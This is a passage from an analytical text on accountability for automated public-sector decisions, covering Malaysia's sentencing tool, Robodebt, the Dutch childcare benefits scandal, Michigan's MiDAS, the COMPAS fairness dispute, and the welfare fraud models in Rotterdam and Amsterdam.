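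*Malaysia* (2026), from the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, describes a version of the sentencing software that the judiciary announced in 2021 for lower courts in the rest of the country. The judge enters the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record and, in drug cases, the quantity of drugs. The software compares these details with past cases and recommends a range of sentences. Officials call the recommendation a non-binding guideline, and the judge passes the binding sentence. Judges have no mandatory training in using AI.

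SoyaCincau's *AI is already being tested in Malaysian courts* (2022) notes that the developer removed race from the model. However, nationality, occupation and marital status may be associated with race, and they are doubtful reasons for a punishment in themselves. Software that learns from past sentences could recommend two extra months for a man because he was unmarried, if earlier judges had tended to do this, though a judge could hardly give him that reason. The recommendations for the rest of the country also come from sentences in Sabah and Sarawak. If judges there were unusually severe, the tool could make sentencing elsewhere more consistent by making it harsher.

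Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer with nearly two decades of experience, was taken aback when a Sabah court used the tool in sentencing his client, according to The Star's *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022). He objected that judges consider mitigating factors and use discretion, which he thought AI could not do. Early figures suggest that judges continued to use their discretion. MalaysiaNow (2022) reports that the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy institute, found that judges followed the tool's recommendation in a third of the cases it analysed. In some of the other cases, judges reduced the suggested sentence because of mitigating factors, and in some they increased it.

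That finding counts against the fear that judges simply obey the software, at least in the pilot. But a tool that judges disregard two times out of three cannot do much to deliver the promised consistency in sentencing. To test whether it does, researchers would have to compare how much sentences for similar offences varied before and after judges began using the tool.

The Oxford institute describes three cases in which courts treated the tool's recommendations differently. In 2020 a magistrate in Sabah sentenced a man named Denis for possessing 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The tool suggested ten months in prison, and the magistrate imposed twelve to deter others. In 2021 a magistrate in Kuala Lumpur fined a man 1,800 ringgit for causing hurt, although the tool had proposed at most 1,000. In 2025 the High Court in Sandakan upheld a ten-month sentence for 0.07 grams, which matched the tool's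 recommendation. A defendant would want to know why the tool suggested the same term for seven times the quantity, although this may be reasonable if the two men had different criminal records.

On appeal, the High Court in Sabah reduced Denis's sentence without explaining why, so neither he nor the next magistrate could learn from the decision whether the ten months the tool had recommended was too long.

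## Official inquiries into automated welfare decisions

An official inquiry can examine a whole scheme, demand internal emails and question the people who wrote them, whereas an appeal court usually sees one case and the papers that the parties file. Australia, the Netherlands and the American state of Michigan all held inquiries or reviews after their benefits agencies used software and wrongly accused thousands of people of taking money they were not entitled to. The Australian and Michigan systems mostly applied fixed rules, and the Dutch tax office used a fairly simple statistical model to choose whom to check, so the three cases are better evidence about delegation than about modern AI. They are also all failures. Governments do not hold inquiries into systems that pay the right people, so inquiries cannot show how often automated decisions work.

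### How Robodebt created false debts

Australians on benefits report their earnings every two weeks, and the law bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office has records only of what an employer paid them over a longer period, often a whole year. From July 2015 to November 2019, under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services divided the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported.

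Suppose a man earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses his job, and spends the other 13 on benefit, correctly reporting that he earned nothing. His tax record shows A$26,000, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, he seems to have received A$425 too much in each fortnight on benefit. The department demands A$5,525 (13 × A$425), none of which he owes. Averaging is accurate for someone with the same pay all year, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work. Peter Whiteford explained on Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

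Officials had compared the same two sets of records for years before Robodebt. According to the Robodebt Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), they used to treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year, officers selected the roughly 20,000 most suspicious cases, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, the averaged figure became a debt unless the recipient disproved it, and the government planned to process 866,857 mismatches from three tax years.

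This was close to the fourth level in Ms Hart's case, where a decision stands unless a human changes it, but here the human who had to act was the recipient, who often did not know this. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, partly because the department was writing to old addresses about old claims. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Some people needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Others logged on and correctly confirmed their annual income, but the department did not warn them that it would then spread that figure evenly over the year. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had put through the online system. It also added a 10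 per cent penalty, apparently without considering whether it had legal grounds for one.

### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with a law based on actual fortnightly income. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, received a briefing in February 2015 that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March, the paper for Cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved the plan three weeks later as part of a package that ministers expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

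Several bodies could have stopped the scheme after that. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, opened an inquiry in early 2017, when newspapers were reporting many debts that were demonstrably wrong. The Department of Social Services gave him a new opinion from one of its lawyers that supported averaging without citing any statute or case. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 opinion but falsely told him that the plan had since changed. In April he reported that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and ministers used his report to answer critics for the next two years.

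People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won because its members held that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department then corrected those debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. It should have appealed the decisions or changed its practice. Few outsiders could see the pattern because the tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that the practice was unlawful, but the Department of Social Services never asked for a final version.

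In Bovens's terms, the tribunal was an accountability forum, but it could consider only one debt at a time. The Ombudsman could examine the whole scheme but relied on officials to tell him the truth.

Two Federal Court cases ended the practice. In the first, brought by Madeleine Masterton, government lawyers advised in March 2019 that averaging had no legal basis. The department could defend averaging in court and get a ruling, or recalculate Masterton's debt as zero and hope the case would end. It chose to recalculate, but also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who confirmed in September that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government then settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and agreed to a court declaration to the same effect. In November 2019 it announced that it would stop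 raising debts based solely on averaged tax data.

None of this involved a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes. The method was simple enough to work out by hand, and lawyers had understood what was wrong with it before it was introduced.

### What Robodebt cost

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it promised to refund that money and cancel the remaining debts. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved a further A$112 million to settle a class action. He called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration", but he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known it was unlawful, and wrote that a blunder is usually a more likely explanation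 than a conspiracy.

In August 2022 a new government set up the Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. It questioned 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had never seen. Victims used those documents to reopen the settlement and allege misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong in which an official knows, or recklessly ignores, that an act is unlawful and likely to cause harm. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, more than four times the first settlement. There was no trial, so no court has ruled on the misfeasance claims.

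In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. The judge thought the victims would have found it hard to prove misfeasance against individual officials, but that if they had proved it, holding the government liable for the officials' misfeasance would have been "smooth sailing".

Most victims can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. People who repaid money they did not owe can take A$1,750 without proving anything further. People who repaid nothing, or no more than they owed, can take A$1,000 if they show that the false debt harmed them. An assessment can lead to a much larger payment, including up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. It pays nothing to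 people who received a letter and then supplied accurate pay records from which officials calculated a debt. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists expected dates of October 2026 to March 2027 for fixed payments and mid-2028 for the first individual payments, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is about the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements. If the figure was calculated that way, roughly A$1 billion of it is money the government claimed but never collected. Excluding refunds as well leaves the settlements, which will cost taxpayers about A$660 million before the government's own legal and administrative costs, which they also bear.

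### What happened to the Robodebt officials

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) looked for both personal mistakes and structural defects, as Thompson says an inquiry should. To address the structural defects, it recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear route to a review, and let independent experts inspect the rules. It also recommended giving a body the power to audit such systems. Other recommendations did not concern software, such as attaching legal advice to the papers that Cabinet ministers read. The government accepted all the recommendations fully or in principle, according to Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*.

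Morrison, who became prime minister in 2018, knew that the plan used averaging and that officials had said it needed legislation, but he did not ask why the Cabinet paper no longer mentioned this need. The Commission concluded that he "allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not make that obvious inquiry". In a sealed chapter, it referred Morrison and five senior officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

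The National Anti-Corruption Commission began investigating in April 2025, almost two years later, and published its report in March 2026. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six people had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission found no corrupt conduct by Morrison or the other three, who included Kathryn Campbell, the former head of the Department of Human Services.

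*Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (Morrison, 2026) treated the National Anti-Corruption Commission's findings as a rejection of the Royal Commission's main findings about him. The two bodies do disagree about how far he was to blame. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the anti-corruption investigators blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to see that the advice was misleading. But they were investigating whether he was corrupt, and a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt. Three months later, Beach quoted the Royal Commission's criticism of Morrison at length.

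Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result of the investigation. A finding of corruption needs proof only on the balance of probabilities, whereas a criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the law bars prosecutors from using key admissions that the investigators obtained. Witnesses may reveal more to an inquiry if a criminal court cannot use their answers, but this also makes it harder to convict them of what they reveal.

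Public service discipline reached more people. A taskforce found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS News' *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Campbell accounted for 12 of the breaches, which included failing to ensure that anyone sought legal advice. Discipline has little effect on people who have already left, and the Royal Commission had recommended changing the law so that the authorities could at least make a formal declaration against them. The blame did go to senior people rather than the call-centre staff who might have ended up in Elish's moral crumple zone.

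Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, lost A$11,500 from her bank account overnight in 2017, although she had agreed to a payment plan. After the government had closed every investigation that the Royal Commission had prompted, she told reporters that the lack of consequences was "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch officials were more involved in individual decisions than Australian officials, and the result was arguably worse. The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefit in advance to parents, who add their own contribution and pay the nursery or childminder. From 2013 it used a statistical model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The model took into account whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in July 2020 was unlawful and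 discriminatory.

Using nationality in this way can produce results that seem to justify it. Suppose that one parent in ten has lost a receipt, whatever their nationality. If officials check 500 foreign parents and 100 Dutch ones, they will find 50 foreign parents with missing paperwork and only ten Dutch parents. Someone who looks only at those totals will think that foreign parents lose receipts more often. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* also says that officials who received high-scoring files got no explanation of the scores, so they knew that a parent was under suspicion but not why.

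The model selected parents for checks, and a separate rule determined how much they lost. The tax office read the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their whole contribution were entitled to nothing. For example, a family might have childcare costs of €12,000, a benefit of €10,000 and a contribution of €2,000, but be able to prove they had paid only €1,700 of that contribution. A proportionate approach would reclaim €250, whereas the tax office would reclaim the full €10,000. If it also decided that the parents had acted with intent or gross negligence, it could refuse them an affordable payment plan. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019.

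Officials identified some victims without the model. A team looking for organised fraud stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency, and officials also used nationality in some of those investigations. A better model would therefore not have prevented the scandal. If the recovery rule had been proportionate, even a discriminatory model would have done much less harm, though it would have been no more lawful.

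As in Australia, the benefits office did not act on an internal warning. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer there, advised that the office had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. The National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion about the same group that August. It still took two news organisations, a few members of parliament and a persistent lawyer for the parents, Eva González Pérez, to bring the matter into the open.

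A Dutch parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020. It found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed ministers, the tax office, parliament for the harsh legislation, and the administrative courts for upholding it. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. Rutte's party won that election and he stayed in office. A second committee examined Dutch anti-fraud policy more widely. Its report, *Blind to People and the Law*, published in February 2024, found that all three branches of the state had failed and that similar injustices could happen again.

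Prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal case, citing the state's immunity and finding no grounds to suspect individual officials. The government offered each recognised victim at least €30,000, and nearly 70,000 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023. By 2025 it had recognised about 40,000 of them, but many were still waiting for officials to assess losses above the minimum, such as a lost home or career. These assessments require the individual attention that the tax office had originally failed to give families, because officials have to reconstruct years of each family's finances.

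### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

Two years before Australia, Michigan's unemployment agency made a very similar error. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared the earnings people reported while on unemployment benefits with what employers had paid them over a quarter. In some cases the software spread the quarter's pay evenly across its 13 weeks. A woman who earned $5,200 in the first four weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned $400 in every week. If she truthfully reported no earnings for the remaining nine weeks, she would appear to be lying.

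Australia's department claimed that people owed money, while Michigan's agency also found that people had committed fraud, which requires intent. Its software sent a multiple-choice questionnaire asking, among other things, whether the person had intentionally provided false information. Many people never saw it because it went to an online account they had stopped using. If someone did not reply within ten days, the software could record a finding of fraud without an official's involvement. The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, so a supposed overpayment of $3,000 could become a debt of $15,000 before interest. The agency could then take the money from wages and tax refunds.

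Michigan's agency stopped making fully automated findings of fraud in 2015, after claimants had sued it in federal court. Its later review of old cases, unlike the other two inquiries, gave separate error rates for decisions made with and without human involvement. Of the 40,195 findings the software made alone between October 2013 and August 2015, 85 per cent were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of another 22,589 in which an official took some part.

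The agency did not assign cases to officials at random, and the cases they handled may have been stronger or weaker from the start, so the figures do not show that human involvement halved the errors. Officials still took part in almost 10,000 false findings of fraud, so their involvement was a poor safeguard, even if it was better than nothing.

Refunds did not compensate people for what they had lost while the agency held their money. Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued the state in 2015. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, that people can sue the state for damages if it takes their property without the due process that Michigan's constitution guarantees. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October.

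### Discovery, delay and sanctions compared

| | Who forced the error into the open | How long the practice lasted | Who paid | What happened to individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Recipients, journalists and legal aid lawyers | More than four years, to November 2019 | Australian taxpayers | Two findings of serious corruption, 12 people in breach of the code of conduct, no prosecutions |
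| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents and their lawyer, the Ombudsman, journalists and members of parliament | From the mid-2000s to October 2019 for the all-or-nothing rule | Dutch taxpayers | The government resigned; prosecutors opened no case |
| MiDAS | Claimants and their lawyers | Almost two years, to August 2015 | The state of Michigan | The state moved the agency's director to other work |

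In each country, the people under suspicion did the most to expose the error, although they had the least money and information. Australian and Dutch officials already had sound legal advice on file. Requiring agencies to explain their software would not have been enough, because the officials who received that advice already understood the rule well enough. They lacked a reason to stop using it, and in Australia the expected savings gave them a reason to continue.

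Lawsuits ended the practice sooner in Michigan than in Australia, perhaps because the Michigan claimants went to a court that could rule on the whole system and not only on their own debts. Personal sanctions came late, if at all, and were mostly for dishonesty. Withnell and Wilson were found corrupt for misleading people, not for helping run a scheme that produced false debts. An anti-corruption body would probably not have made a finding against an official who openly defended averaging and never checked whether it worked.

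The Australian department ran pilots in 2015 but launched the online system the next year without properly evaluating them. With little effort, it could have taken 300 of the averaged debts and asked the employers for fortnightly pay records, as its officers used to do. It would then have known how many were false before it began sending out 20,000 letters a week.

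## Audits of risk scores in welfare and criminal justice

An auditor takes a sample of a system's outputs, finds out what was true in each case, and counts the mistakes. Checking 300 Robodebt demands against real pay records, for example, would have been a small audit. Auditors of risk scores do this for thousands of people, and usually also check whether some groups bear more of the mistakes than others. Risk scores are harder to audit than debts because a score is an estimate, which no single case can prove wrong. Auditors also have to choose how to count mistakes, and that choice can change the result, as it did in the dispute over COMPAS, an American score for the risk of reoffending.

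### ProPublica's study of COMPAS

The company Northpointe, now called equivant, developed COMPAS and keeps its formula secret. Defendants answer a questionnaire after arrest. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* gives two of the questionnaire's 137 questions: whether the defendant's parents have ever been to prison, and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. The software produces scores from 1 to 10, which the company labels low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Some other courts consult them in sentencing, a use that Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed in 2016 with warnings.

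In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica published the best-known audit of these scores. According to its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the pretrial cases and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. The matching produced errors in just under 4 per cent of a sample they checked. They counted anyone charged with a new crime within two years as having reoffended, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates, and treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

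| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| Scored low, among those who did reoffend | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Reoffended, among those scored medium or high | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

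ProPublica emphasised the third and fourth rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score, and white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than black ones to have a low score. Northpointe's reply relied on the last row. About six in ten defendants with a medium or high score reoffended in both groups, so a judge could interpret such a score in the same way whatever the defendant's race.

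ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly, but they divided the same number, the 805 black defendants wrongly scored as medium or high risk, by different totals. ProPublica divided it by the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend, and Northpointe by the 2,174 who had medium or high scores. ProPublica's figure matters most to a defendant who is not going to reoffend and wants to know his chance of getting a bad score, while Northpointe's matters most to a judge who wants to know how far to trust a bad score.

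Matias Barenstein, an economist, later found that ProPublica's sample kept too many people who had reoffended. This inflated the reoffending rates in both groups and made higher-risk scores seem right more often than they were, but it had little effect on the false positive rates.

### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that the clash was not peculiar to COMPAS. Any score that is equally trustworthy for two groups will make unequal errors if the groups reoffend at different rates. The proof rests on one equation:

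FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags. The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag.

The equation follows from counting. In a group of 1,000 defendants of whom half reoffend (p = 0.5), a tool with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 flags 60 per cent of the 500 reoffenders, or 300 people. With a PPV of 0.6, those 300 are 60 per cent of everyone flagged, so the tool also flags 200 people who do not reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore 200 out of the 500 who do not reoffend, or 40 per cent.

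In a second group of 1,000 people, 400 reoffend. An equally good tool correctly flags 240 of them and wrongly flags 160 of the 600 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 26.7 per cent. Flags are as reliable as in the first group, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders, but people who do not reoffend are 50 per cent more likely to be flagged in the first group than in the second.

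If the tool had equal false positive rates and an equal PPV in both groups, its false negative rates would have to differ. To bring the first group's false positive rate down to 26.7 per cent, the tool would have to miss 60 per cent of that group's reoffenders, compared with 40 per cent in the other. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool never flags anyone wrongly. Chouldechova notes that two other teams reached similar results at about the same time. One of them, Kleinberg and colleagues, showed that if each score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups, the groups will generally differ in the average score of their reoffenders, their non-reoffenders or both.

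Most of the gap that ProPublica found fits this explanation. If black defendants had reoffended at the same rate as white defendants, with the PPV and FNR unchanged, the equation would give them a false positive rate of about 27 per cent instead of 45, close to the 23 per cent for white defendants.

The gap can still cause harm. Chouldechova analysed its effects when a higher score brings a harsher penalty. Suppose a court jails everyone with a medium or high score for 30 days and releases everyone else. At ProPublica's error rates, black defendants who were not going to reoffend would spend about 13 days in jail on average, and white ones about 7. If a high score instead brought a place on a drug treatment programme, wrongly low scores would do more harm, and these went mostly to white defendants. Which measure of fairness matters therefore depends partly on what officials do with the score,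 which statistics cannot determine.

Both sides also assumed that official records showed who had reoffended. If police in Broward County were more likely to arrest a black man than a white man who did the same thing, some of the difference in recorded reoffending rates came from policing. Northpointe's defence would then be weaker, because scores that predict arrest equally well for both groups would overstate how often black defendants commit crimes.

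The scores also do less well on Northpointe's test when men and women are compared. In ProPublica's data, 61 per cent of men with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 48 per cent of women with high scores, so a judge who treated the same score alike for both would be too hard on women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Whether people predict any better

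A biased score might still be an improvement if judges predict reoffending less accurately without it. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS with people who had little or no experience of criminal justice. Each of the 400 participants, recruited online, read 50 short descriptions of Broward County defendants, giving sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. The participants' predictions were right 62 per cent of the time and those of COMPAS 65 per cent. A simple formula that used only two facts about each defendant was almost as accurate as COMPAS.

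Dressel and Farid contrasted those two facts with the 137 that they said COMPAS used. The company, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 answers describe a defendant's needs, such as housing or treatment, and do not enter the risk score. This correction is fair and makes the contrast smaller, but it does not change how accurate COMPAS is.

A more serious objection is that the experiment made the task unusually easy for people. Participants saw only a few relevant facts and learned after each guess whether they were right. A judge reads long reports full of irrelevant detail and may never find out what a defendant did next. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with 645 participants and varied these conditions. With the original data and immediate feedback, people again did about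 as well as COMPAS. When they predicted violent crime without feedback, they were right 60 per cent of the time, while COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time.

That gap is not decisive, because only 11 per cent of the defendants in that sample committed a new violent crime. Someone who predicted that nobody would do so would also have been right 89 per cent of the time. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested how well people and tools ranked defendants. In cases from another state, where people and a tool called the LSI-R both had detailed information, the half of defendants whom people ranked as riskiest included 58 per cent of those who reoffended, barely better than chance. The half that the LSI-R ranked as riskiest included 74 per cent.

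The experiments support a modest claim, that statistical tools rank people by risk better than untrained readers do when the information is messy. Even so, 65 per cent accuracy is a weak basis for jailing anyone, and the experiments do not show that the tools outperform experienced judges, because no judges took part.

American courts still use such tools. Equivant was still publishing defences of COMPAS in 2024, according to the reading list in CUNY's *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars*. Many courts use a rival, the Public Safety Assessment, which has a published formula based on nine facts about a defendant's age, charges and record, and requires no interview. The Justice Department revised PATTERN, its tool for federal prisoners, after a 2021 review found that some versions overestimated the risk for black men. A published formula lets a defence lawyer check the arithmetic in a client's score,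 but Chouldechova's equation still applies to the tool.

### The problem of rare offences

Welfare agencies use similar scores to choose whom to investigate for fraud. The low base rate of misreporting causes a second difficulty there, because most of the people flagged may have done nothing wrong. Suppose a city has 10,000 claimants, of whom 5 per cent, or 500, have misreported something. Its model flags 60 per cent of those 500 and 10 per cent of the other 9,500, which is 300 people who misreported and 950 who did not. Only 24 per cent of the 1,250 people flagged have misreported anything.

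The city could truthfully say that this model is nearly five times as good as random selection, which would produce a list where 5 per cent of people had misreported, and a claimant could object that it is wrong about three in four of the people it flags. If 21 per cent of claimants had misreported, the same model would be right about 61 per cent of the people it flagged. An accuracy figure from one city, or from a data set full of known offenders, may therefore be badly misleading about another city.

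How much the 950 false alarms matter depends on what an investigation involves. In the Netherlands, officials can demand a claimant's bank statements, summon her to an interview, and visit her home and count the toothbrushes to check for an undeclared partner. A letter asking for a missing payslip would be much easier to justify on such weak evidence.

### Rotterdam

Rotterdam started using a model to predict welfare fraud in 2017, with help from the consulting firm Accenture. The model ranked about 30,000 people on welfare, and each year the city investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, hundreds of people lost their benefits after the model flagged them for investigation.

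Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked dozens of cities for details of such systems, and only Rotterdam handed over its model. The city cited privacy in refusing to release the records of past investigations used to train the model. But it sent the reporters some charts, and the file used to draw them turned out to contain those records, without names, so the reporters could run the model on the details of 12,707 people.

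The reporters made two copies of the data, changed one characteristic in each, and compared the scores. For example, they made everyone a woman in one copy and a man in the other, and kept all else the same. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score in the top tenth. People who struggled with Dutch were more than twice as likely to score that high as proficient speakers. The model used about 20 variables on language, which is a close proxy for ethnic background in a Dutch welfare office. When the reporters combined several characteristics, a migrant mother was over five times as likely to reach the top tenth as a single Dutch man.

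Some of these results came from poor data. Being young raised a person's score more than any other factor, but the records included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The model also ignored the content of caseworkers' written comments. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) reports that the system converted any comment into a 1 and a blank into a 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" counted the same as "shows no desire to achieve results". The manual did not tell caseworkers that the model would use their comments.

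The reporters could not calculate error rates for each group because the city withheld the results of past investigations. They could show that the model flagged more women than men, but not whether women had broken more rules. ProPublica, by contrast, knew what defendants did after they were scored but could not examine how COMPAS calculated its scores. An auditor needs both outcome data and access to the model to tell whether a score is wrong more often about one group and which inputs cause the difference.

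The city's own evaluation found the model 50 per cent better than random selection. Random checks found that about 21 per cent of recipients had broken some rule, so if the city was comparing success rates, roughly two in three of the people the model selected had broken none. The "fraud" it was meant to detect also included honest mistakes on forms.

Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, over a year before the reporters published their audit, so the audit did not cause the suspension. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it suspended the model because its own tests had found bias it could not remove, while the Pulitzer Center cites a critical outside review. The city accepted the reporters' main findings. Its code included a test for bias against particular groups that staff had never run, although they had run similar ones.

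### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam knew about these failures, and about the national childcare benefits scandal, when it developed its own model, Smart Check. Staff already screened every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who found nothing wrong in more than half of those cases. The city wanted software to do this screening so that there would be fewer investigations and a higher share of them would be justified. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes a project that followed almost every recommendation for responsible AI.

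The developers chose a type of model whose calculations people can follow. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city consulted its data protection officer and the firm Deloitte, and both approved. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, the city planned for one official to confirm that a flagged application deserved investigation, another to investigate it, and a third to decide. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much.

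The city then tested the model on about a year of recent applications and had experts re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later obtained the totals for different groups. The city could not legally release individual records, so the reporters wrote the tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back the results. The reporters had to place some trust in the city, and staff could not reproduce all of their own earlier figures exactly. But the arrangement let outsiders calculate the error rates that were missing in Rotterdam.

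| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Much as in the COMPAS dispute, which group fared worse depended on the measure. Non-Dutch applicants fared worse in the first three rows and Dutch applicants in the last. The city chose the second row as its measure of fairness because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly across groups. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be investigated needlessly. But an applicant whose form was in order would care more about the third row, where the difference is 70 per cent. The city's reason was sensible, but its choice made the disparity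 look less than half as large as it does in the third row.

The test also measured how fair the existing process was, which few agencies do. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and people of other nationalities.

To correct the model, the developers reduced the weight it gave to past applicants with non-Western nationality whose applications had contained serious problems, and increased the weight of those whose applications had not. They did the reverse for applicants with Western nationality. This weakened the link the model learned between problems and characteristics common among non-Western applicants. On the old applications, the two groups' shares of false alarms became almost equal. However, the difference between parents and non-parents grew, which the city had not checked for.

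In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had but was hardly any better at finding applications with problems. The bias had also returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, who was in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot.

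Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the cut-off score for flagging applications too low. More than half of the past cases used to train the model had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers had been flagging only about 7 per cent of people. A higher cut-off could have fixed the excess investigations, but the choice of cut-off would not explain why the bias changed direction.

Chance may be part of the explanation. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 110 women and 90 men, women would be 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged. A difference at least that large would turn up in about one pilot in eight even if the model treated both sexes alike. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing. More data would have helped settle the question, but collecting it would have put more applicants through investigations that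 the city already had reason to think unfair.

### Two readings of Amsterdam

On a favourable reading, accountability worked. The city decided beforehand what would count as success, measured it, let journalists check the results and stopped when the model failed. The politician responsible explained himself to an elected council that could have censured him, which is close to what Bovens means by accountability. The project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, far less than Australia spent on Robodebt after its lawyers first warned against it.

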